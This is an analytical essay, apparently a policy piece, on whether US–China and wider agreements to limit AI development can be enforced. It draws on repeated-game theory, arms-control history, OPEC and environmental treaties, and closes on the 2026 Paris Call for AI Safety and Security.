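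In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models' choices over the first five rounds varied widely.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

Most of the models also used a narrower range of strategies than people did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, people's races fell into all eleven groups, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but telling it to act as a risk-loving executive reversed the pattern.

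A language model can choose cautiously without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Showing it the arithmetic for each choice raised its share of Unsafe moves from 52% to 61%. A government that asked a language model for advice on a race might therefore get an answer that depended mostly on which model it used and how it worded the question.

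### Disagreement about timing

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Spread evenly over the remaining time, that is about 17–37% per six months. If such a system ended the game, an agreement with a detection rate of 0.2 would not hold even at the lower figure. An agreement with a detection rate of 0.5 could hold at the higher figure, but not if the prize for cheating also grew.

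These forecasts probably overstate the problem. AI that outperforms experts would not necessarily settle the rivalry between two nuclear powers, especially if both had it within months. The forecasts also describe development without the deliberate slowdown that a working agreement would bring. Whether the threat of permanent racing deters cheating depends on the chance of a breakthrough while both sides hold back, which a strict limit should reduce. Expectations can then reinforce themselves, because governments that trust the limit think they have more time and so have more reason to keep to it, while those that expect it to fail think a breakthrough is near and have less.

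Forecasters also mean different things by a breakthrough. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His co-founder Hassabis uses a stricter definition, and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that he expected AGI within two to three years.

An agreement holds only if the more impatient government has reason to keep it. Suppose the detection rate is 0.3, so restraint can survive a breakthrough chance of up to 23% per period. If Washington puts the chance at 10% and Beijing at 30%, Beijing gains by cheating, although Washington sees no reason for either side to cheat. If Washington learned of Beijing's estimate, it would expect cheating and race as well. Each government would also have a reason to sound more patient than it was.

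Estimates of when a breakthrough will come can change faster than treaties. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). If each date means a 50% chance of superhuman AI by the middle of that year, the chance of a breakthrough in each six-month period rises from about 7% to 21%, and the lowest detection rate that can sustain cooperation rises from 0.18 to 0.27. Inspections designed around the earlier forecast would then be too weak.

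Some writers see the uncertain period before AGI as the main danger. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make the strategic situation more stable, though the volume as a whole leaves open whether the ambiguity before AGI or the race towards it is riskier. Acceleration would shorten the time in which governments had to guess at each other's progress. But it would also raise the chance of a breakthrough in each remaining period, and a limit would be hardest to sustain when that chance is high.

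## Whether punishment would be carried out

In the running example, both states race for a year after an alarm. At the start of that year, each could gain about 1.75 if both ignored the alarm and returned to restraint immediately. This is true whichever state was at fault, so either could propose returning to restraint without first proving its innocence.

A state considering cheating can work this out too. Two periods of racing deter cheating only if the states skip no more than 31% of the punishments, as the table on forgiveness showed. The threat of permanent racing deters cheating even if they skip 87%. But each state would lose at least 6.9 from permanent racing, so the states would be much keener to cancel it.

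In Green and Porter's cartel, no firm gains by backing out of a price war on its own, but all of them would gain by agreeing to call it off. Governments that negotiate with each other could likewise agree to call off a punishment.

### Punishments that survive a second negotiation

Game theorists usually test a threat by asking whether any single player would want to back out of it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, added a test for players who can renegotiate. They call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a point where both players would rather follow what it prescribes at some other point. Trigger strategies fail this test because, during the punishment, both players would prefer to act as if no alarm had occurred. An agreement to race forever passes because it prescribes the same thing at every point. A stronger version also requires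 that the players never both prefer another weakly renegotiation-proof arrangement.

Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation even if they can renegotiate punishments. This disproved Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only permanent defection could survive renegotiation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As in contrite tit-for-tat, the offender cooperates for a time while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim gains from the punishment, so it has no reason to call it off.

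Farrell and Maskin found the general condition for two patient players. For each player, there must be a pair of moves that keeps that player below its agreed payoff, however it responds, and gives the other player at least its own agreed payoff. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrects a mistake in their proof, and the condition still suffices. In the running example, the pair of moves is restraint by the accused and racing by the accuser. The accuser then gets 1.5, and the accused could get at most 0 in that period, by racing as well. Mutual restraint gives each player 1, so the condition holds.

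With perfect monitoring, a state that cheats gains 0.5 and loses 1.5 in the next period, when it does penance. Restraint therefore holds if the discount factor is at least 1/3, the same threshold as under a grim trigger, which punishes cheating with permanent racing. An accused state that refused its penance would also gain 0.5, by getting 0 instead of -0.5, but would then owe another period of penance, which costs it 1.5. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, credit van Damme with the general result that the possibility of renegotiation doesn't raise the patience required for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

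Cooperation is harder to sustain in some other games. Farrell and Maskin show that two firms competing by undercutting each other's prices can share the full monopoly profit only if neither gets much less than a third of it, because a firm with a smaller share would have too little to lose by undercutting the other.

### Penance with false alarms

Suppose that alarms are public and name the state responsible. Each state is wrongly accused in 2.5% of periods, so the overall false alarm rate is still 5%. A state that cheats raises its own chance of being accused from 0.025 to 0.5. One period of penance then costs it an expected

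0.9 × 0.475 × 1.5 ≈ 0.64

which is more than the 0.5 it gains.

Penance also lowers the two states' combined payoff less than mutual racing does, by 1 per period instead of 2, because the accuser's gain offsets part of the accused's loss. The accused loses more per period than it would in a race, so the punishment can be shorter.

| Detection rate | Periods of mutual racing needed | Average value kept | Periods of penance needed | Average value kept |
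|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.89 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 0.15 | 13 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 0.13 | No length is enough | 0 | 5 | 0.92 |

The lower rows hold only if inspectors watch a state much more closely during its penance than before, for example by checking that its large clusters are idle. A state that has just begun a long penance would lose little from a second accusation, because it would only restart the punishment the state is already serving.

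Penance is hard for an innocent state to accept. If the scheme works, nobody cheats, so only innocent states serve penance, each about once in twenty years. The state would have to hold back for six months while its main rival raced ahead. Refusing would leave it worse off in the long run, by the same calculation that applies to a guilty state, but its leaders would have to defend that calculation to a public that knew the accusation was false.

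The lead the accuser builds might also last. Six months of racing by the accuser roughly restores the balance if the accused really did race in secret for six months, but creates an imbalance if the alarm was false. If the lead lasted as in the earlier example, the accuser would gain 1.4 from one penance instead of 0.5.

The accuser therefore profits from accusing. A government that could start a penance on its own word would have reason to make accusations as often as possible, and they would soon be no more credible than the inflated charges of the Cold War, so someone other than the accuser has to decide whether an alarm has occurred. The agreement could also limit the accuser's racing during the penance so that it did no better than under mutual restraint. The accuser would then gain nothing from a false charge, but it would also have no strong reason to insist on the punishment.

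The states may renegotiate even penance if they can pay each other, which players in Farrell and Maskin's model cannot do. In the running example, both states would prefer any payment between 0.5 and 1.5 to going through with the penance. If they split the difference at 1, a state that cheated would expect to lose only about 0.43, so cheating would be worthwhile. The payment has to be at least 1.17 to deter it.

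### Knowing whom to punish

States can impose penance only if they can tell which of them to punish. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) models players who all see the same noisy signal. It proves that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself, provided the signals are informative enough. The central condition is that the players can tell any two possible violators apart, because a violation by one never produces the same pattern of signals as a violation by the other.

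The price in Green and Porter's cartel doesn't show who cheated, so the cartel can only punish everybody, and the profit lost in a price war goes to no one. When signals show who cheated, the group can take value from the suspect and give it to the others. Patient states could even offset accusations against each other, so that if one state still had a penance to complete when an alarm named the other, the two penances would cancel out.

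Transfers of this kind also help prevent renegotiation. *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* (2006) points out that if every continuation of an arrangement is efficient, the players can never all prefer a different continuation.

To deter cheating in the running example, an alarm has to name the right state at least 83% of the time. If it named the wrong state half the time, a state that cheated would lose an expected 0.2 from one period of penance, because it would be the one allowed to race whenever the alarm was wrong.

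A hidden data centre in a state's own territory would be easy to attribute to that state. A cluster in a third country, rented through a chain of shell companies, might be harder to attribute. The agreement could reduce the doubt by making each state answerable for any large cluster that its companies own or rent, wherever it is. Inspectors would then have to trace only the customer, without establishing who in government knew.

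### Racing and export controls

Most models assume that states punish a violation by resuming the race, which any state with chips and researchers can do. Racing also brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to avoid. The threat is believable only if the injured state would rather race than wait. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, it prefers to race only if the strategic position it would recover is worth more than the added cost and risk.

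That condition is hardest to meet for the state that fears AI most. In the earlier example where racing alone could end in disaster, a government that put the risk at 1% was still tempted to cheat. One that put it at 10% would value racing alone at only 0.35, so it would not want to race even as the accuser in a penance. The less worried government would want to carry out its threat to race, but it is the one that needs deterring, and the more worried government would not want to carry out its own threat.

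Katzke and Futerman think little enforcement will be needed, because once leaders understand how dangerous a race is, the prospect of conflict may be enough to keep them to the agreement. This follows from their trust dilemma, in which a state does not want to race if the other does not. The argument does not apply to two governments that disagree about the danger.

Export controls let one side punish the other without building anything dangerous itself. The United States and its allies could cut China off from advanced chips and the machines that make them, and China could withhold the rare earth metals that many American and allied manufacturers depend on.

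Chip export controls have two weaknesses as a punishment, though. First, the United States already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons. Restrictions that apply whether or not China cheats cannot deter cheating, so Washington would have to relax them when the agreement began so that it could reimpose them if China cheated. Second, controls work slowly, because a state that has just been cut off keeps the chips it has.

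The second is that controls hurt the exporter's own companies, which makes them easy to bargain away. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, shortly after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The deal probably spared both economies a good deal of harm, but it was the kind of joint cancellation that Farrell and Maskin's test is about, and it could give some reassurance to a government planning a violation.

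### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a harsher possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would provoke its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected this response. The three call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

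Sabotage has two advantages over racing as a punishment. It sets back the accused while leaving the accuser's programme intact, so the accuser has little reason not to carry it out. It also removes the accused's lead, so even a state that expects to win any race has to fear losing its data centres.

However, the accused can retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns that attacks could escalate into war. It also predicts that covert sabotage will become harder as AI improves surveillance. If the projects became very resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

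Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also consider the arrangement fragile, because it is stable only while rivals can see into each other's projects and disrupt them, and they may lose either ability. The leading laboratories would need security that keeps out terrorists but not a rival's intelligence service. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but they also list slower AI development and the need for little cooperation as advantages of the arrangement.

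Poor observation is a more immediate problem, because sabotage depends on spotting the right project at the right time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a breakthrough that left no trace in chips or buildings. The article's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government that thought its rival was about to strike would also have a reason to strike first.

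In the running example, an alarm could leave a government only about 53% sure that its rival had cheated, so an attack based on that evidence would hit an innocent state almost half the time. Such a mistake may start a war, whereas a year of racing after a false alarm can end on schedule.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. They want states to develop ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They propose building data centres away from cities and suggest that AI-assisted inspection could help once development needs fewer chips in one place. They answer the charge that they are calling for attacks on other countries by saying that they are describing a standoff that may soon exist, much as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence, and proposing ways to keep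 it stable.

The plan to start with covert measures is the best answer to the problem of mistakes, because a cyberattack on the wrong cluster does less harm than a missile strike. The other answers are weaker. AI Frontiers objects that inspection tools that do not exist yet may arrive after AI development has passed the critical thresholds. If the two states could reliably tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, they could enforce a negotiated limit with a milder punishment. Sabotage is most useful against a breakout that no later response could undo, and governments would need especially good evidence before using it.

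### How slowly states punish

Governments may take years to act even on good evidence. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors monitored the destruction of the missiles and then watched for new ones until 2001. After that, each side relied on its own intelligence.

According to American officials, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the violation. It fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land. Observers would see a violation only if they put the two sets of tests together.

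| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins test flights, according to American officials |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter privately with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| Early 2017 | American officials say that Russia has deployed the missile |
| December 2017 | Washington announces sanctions on two Russian companies and research on a missile of its own |
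| October 2018 | President Trump says that the United States will leave the treaty |
| February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives six months' notice |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

The treaty ended eleven years after the first test and more than six years after the first American complaint. In the running example, a state that cheated for six years without a response would gain more than it lost, even if permanent racing followed.

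The delay was partly due to caution, as the Obama administration wanted to bring Russia back into compliance and keep the treaty, and European allies did not want new missiles on their territory. The evidence was also hard to share. Russia denied the charge, put the missile's range at 480 kilometres and accused the United States of its own violations, including deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise missiles. When Russia displayed what it said was the 9M729's canister in January 2019, the United States dismissed the event because a missile's range cannot be determined from a static display.

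The main sanction available was also a poor one. Leaving the INF Treaty freed the United States to build intermediate-range missiles, and it tested one within three weeks, but it also freed Russia, which had already deployed some. Withdrawal was the arms-control equivalent of both sides racing to develop AI, and the Obama administration had good reason to put it off. When the United States did withdraw, punishing Russia was only part of the reason. Trump also complained that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of such missiles. The United States might have left Russia's violation unpunished for longer under a different president, or if China had had fewer missiles.

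Negotiators have tried to design around such reluctance. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a "snapback" rule, which let any participant restore UN sanctions thirty days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that neither Russia nor China could veto the punishment. Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019, the year after the United States abandoned it. Britain, France and Germany did not use the rule until August 2025, six years after Iran's first breaches and weeks before the rule was due to expire. The sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

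An AI agreement could leave the decision to punish to the inspectors. If they confirmed a violation, the limit on the injured state would loosen automatically for a fixed period, while the violator's would stay in force. Neither government would have to choose confrontation or be able to delay it for the sake of a summit. A false finding would trigger the same response, so the rule would suit only violations that inspectors can confirm beyond reasonable doubt, such as an unregistered cluster they have visited. For anything less certain, governments would still have to decide, and the INF record suggests they would be slow.

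## How the number of states affects restraint

The calculations so far involve two states, but other countries have AI developers. A wider agreement leaves a violator fewer places to move forbidden work. It also increases the number of states that monitors could wrongly accuse.

### Punishing everyone after any alarm

Suppose N states agree to a limit, with the payoffs of the running example, so a lone cheat still gains 0.5. In each six-month period, monitors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability 0.025 and catch a cheating one with probability 0.5. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one alarm when everybody complies is:

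a = 1 - 0.975^N

If one state cheats, there is no alarm only when the monitors miss it and also accuse none of the others:

d = 1 - 0.5 × 0.975^(N-1)

If any alarm sends all states back to racing for as long as deterrence requires, the formula for two states still gives the best attainable value, 1 - 0.5/(likelihood ratio - 1).

| States | Chance of an alarm if all comply | Chance of an alarm if one cheats | Likelihood ratio | Best value |
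|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 51% | 10.4 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 12% | 55% | 4.6 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 22% | 60% | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 40% | 69% | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| 23 | 44% | 71% | 1.6 | None |

With twenty states, a false alarm would occur after about fifteen months of restraint on average, and the states would then have to race for more than four years. With twenty-three, no punishment is long enough. Deterrence would require each state to lose 1.84 from punishment, but a state would lose only 1.70 if cooperation ended forever, because cooperation that breaks down so often is worth little.

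The states could do better by ignoring single alarms and racing only after two or more in the same period. Twenty states would then keep 0.69. But a lone cheat would be punished only if monitors also accused an innocent state in the same period. With thirty-eight or more states, no rule based on the number of alarms deters cheating, even if the threat is permanent racing.

### Punishing only the suspect

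If the penalty falls only on the accused state, the size of the group no longer matters, because cheating raises a state's own chance of punishment from 2.5% to 50% however many members there are. The penalty has to reduce that state's payoff by 0.5/0.475, or about 1.05. A compliant state is punished in 2.5% of periods, so its average payoff is about 0.97.

This assumes that monitors attribute each alarm to the right state and that the other members will carry out the penalty. With twenty members, monitors would accuse an innocent state about once a year, and the others would have to punish it each time.

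Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that large groups generally need targeted penalties to sustain cooperation. They assume each player's conduct contains some independent noise, such as a small chance of breaking a rule by accident. If the group can only punish everybody together, the patience required for cooperation grows exponentially with the number of players. With targeted penalties, cooperation requires far less patience, even if monitors can check only a few players at a time.

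One example is the federation that controls more than 90% of Canada's maple syrup. It has over 7,000 producers and deals with rule-breakers by searching their sugar shacks, impounding their syrup and taking them to court. The producers have no reason to fear a price war. But the federation has the government's backing, so it is a better example of targeted punishment than of self-enforcement.

### How much monitors must learn about each state

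Targeted penalties depend on signals that reveal something about each member. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study what happens when they reveal almost nothing. In a simplified version of their theorem, γ is the most that one player's choice can change the probability of any set of signals, and δ is the discount factor. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, no equilibrium can hold back a player who would gain more from cheating than:

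δγ/(1 - δ)

The result holds for every possible punishment, and a similar one holds when players see different signals. Payoffs in the running example span a range of 2, so the gain of 0.5 from cheating is a quarter of that range. Restraint is therefore impossible if cheating changes the probability of every set of signals by less than 0.25/9, or about 2.8 percentage points.

Inspecting each state separately easily meets this condition, since cheating then raises the chance of an accusation by 47.5 percentage points. The condition is harder to meet if monitors see only a worldwide total, such as the electricity used by all AI data centres. Suppose each state may use 100 units of computation, a state that cheats uses 125, and the estimate of the total has a standard error of 15%. With twenty-four or more states, one state's cheating changes the worldwide total too little for any agreement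 based on that total to work.

Sugaya and Wolitzky give a more general condition. They measure information by how much the signals can reveal about individual players' conduct. Cooperation is impossible if the discount rate (1 minus the discount factor) is much higher than the amount of information per player. A group that doubles in size therefore needs about twice as much information or half the discount rate.

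If random audits reveal each player's conduct with a fixed probability in every period, patient players can cooperate with little more information than the theoretical minimum. An AI inspection body too small to inspect every declared site could choose sites at random.

The condition is less strict if only some players are tempted to cheat. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a seller who might supply poor goods to many buyers. Only the seller needs watching, so adding buyers doesn't make cooperation harder. Similarly, a country with hardly any large computing clusters adds little noise to an AI agreement. If two members had the usual false alarm rate of 2.5% and eighteen others had 0.1% each, punishing everyone after any alarm would preserve 0.93, compared with 0.32 if all twenty states could race.

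### Why ambitious treaties stay small

States must also be willing to join an agreement. Two models in Barrett (1994), *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, suggest that treaties without an outside enforcer do little when many countries share the resource. In one model, countries decide whether to sign, and in the other, they play a repeated game whose punishments must survive renegotiation.

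For example, suppose twenty countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 1, and each cut benefits every country by 0.4. If all twenty cut, each gains 7. But a treaty with only three members is already worthwhile for them, because each gets 1.2 for a cost of 1. If one left, the other two would get only 0.8 each from cutting and would stop, so none of the three leaves. A fourth country would get 0.6 by joining and 1.2 by staying out, so it stays out.

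Now suppose each cut is worth only 0.055 to every country. Members then benefit from cutting only if at least nineteen join, and the treaty would collapse if any of the nineteen left, so they all stay. But even cooperation by all twenty would leave each only 0.1 better off. A country joins when the others would stop cutting without it, and they would readily stop only if they had little to gain from continuing.

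The same logic applies to an AI limit that the United States and China want for their own benefit. They would keep it whether or not Britain joined, so Britain could benefit from a safer world without restricting its own developers. This free riding would do little harm as long as the outsiders could not catch up.

These results depend on the payoffs. A chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food agency, gives an example of a repeated game in which up to 67 countries can sustain full cooperation. But Barrett concluded in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that most real treaties do little to change what states do, though a few succeed.

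### Trade measures and narrower commitments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is one of the successful treaties. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of its success to a ban on trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Members never had to impose the ban. The threat was believable because, without a ban, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. Rich countries also paid for poorer ones to comply, contributing $2.27 billion by July 2007.

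The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had much weaker penalties. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 in the next period, but its limit for that period required its consent, so it could demand a generous one. An AI agreement that punished overuse with a smaller allowance next time would have the same flaw unless the parties fixed future allowances in advance.

States could copy the Montreal Protocol by refusing to sell advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed outside an AI agreement. A few companies dominate these supplies, so the threat could be strong if their governments joined. Members would also have a reason to carry it out, because chips sold to outsiders could undermine the limit. But Barrett points out that conditions for the protocol were unusually good. The companies that made the banned chemicals were well placed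 to sell cheap substitutes, while makers of AI chips have no comparable replacement to sell.

Another option is to ask less of each member. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that a treaty can attract many members if they cooperate only partially. States then have to choose between a lasting agreement that is small and demanding and a short-lived one that is large and weak.

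Barrett proposes dividing the climate problem into separate treaties, each with the enforcement that suits it. For AI, the United States and China might agree to limit training while a wider group controlled chip sales and shared incident reports. But adding a second treaty may not be enough. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that having two agreements instead of one makes a noticeable difference when there are few countries, but very little when there are many.

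### Quota cheating in OPEC

The oil cartel OPEC shows how one large member can sometimes hold a group together. Its thirteen members began setting production quotas in 1982, and many exceeded them or gave secret discounts. Saudi Arabia, the largest producer, cut its own output to keep the price up. Its output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. The other members could therefore cheat without suffering the price drop their extra oil would have caused.

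That autumn Saudi Arabia stopped making up for the others and more than doubled its output by the following summer. The price of oil fell from about $27 a barrel to about $10. In December 1986 the members agreed on new quotas and a target price of $18.

The price collapse resembled the price wars in Green and Porter's model, since it hurt members that had kept to their quotas as well as those that had not. But there was little doubt that members were cheating, so a false alarm was not the cause. Punishment was also not the only motive, since Saudi Arabia was losing revenue and wanted to win back customers from producers outside OPEC, such as Britain and Norway. The collapse brought the members back to negotiations, but they continued to exceed their quotas in later years.

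The United States or China could likewise punish other states by returning to a race, and each has enough computing power for the threat to matter. Before 1985, Saudi Arabia could also offset another country's extra oil by pumping less, but neither the United States nor China could offset a third state's forbidden model by training fewer models of its own.

### A two-power core and everyone else

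An agreement between the United States and China would cover the states most able to race, but it would hold only while both thought outsiders were far enough behind. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower six months behind catches up in twelve months. Even if its own research were only a tenth as fast, it would catch up in about 25 months, because it learns mostly from the leader. A country with few chips might also learn more slowly and take longer, but the two countries would probably still need to bring the strongest outsiders into the agreement within a few years.

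Open-weight models make it easier for states outside the agreement to keep up. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that define a trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a state outside the agreement can have a fairly advanced system without training one, and no later export ban can take it back. During a pause, developers in member states would have to stop at the limit, but developers elsewhere could keep improving the published models. The agreement would need a rule on releasing weights as well as one on training.

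Monitoring is harder when each country has several developers, even if only two governments sign. Suppose each country has five major developers, and monitors wrongly accuse each compliant developer in 2.5% of periods. False alarms would then be as common as in an agreement among ten states, so punishing everyone after any alarm would preserve only 0.70. Governments could reduce the damage from false alarms by penalising only the accused company, for example by suspending its large training runs while inspectors investigated, but that would not deter a government that had ordered the violation.

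### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration by governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to new signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI.

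*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Three large American companies accepted commitments that the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most for a limit on development, did not.

Signing required little. The developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate". The signatories agreed to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sharing warnings would help. They set no common limit on risk or computing power, so a state has no threshold to cheat on. The treaty models predict that broad, shallow agreements like this one will attract members easily.

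The membership could still matter if governments later wanted to restrict chip sales to outsiders. ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, is based in the Netherlands, and Japan also supplies equipment that chip factories need. But Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the advanced chips and memory, are not on either list.

The published texts also differ on monitoring. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not.
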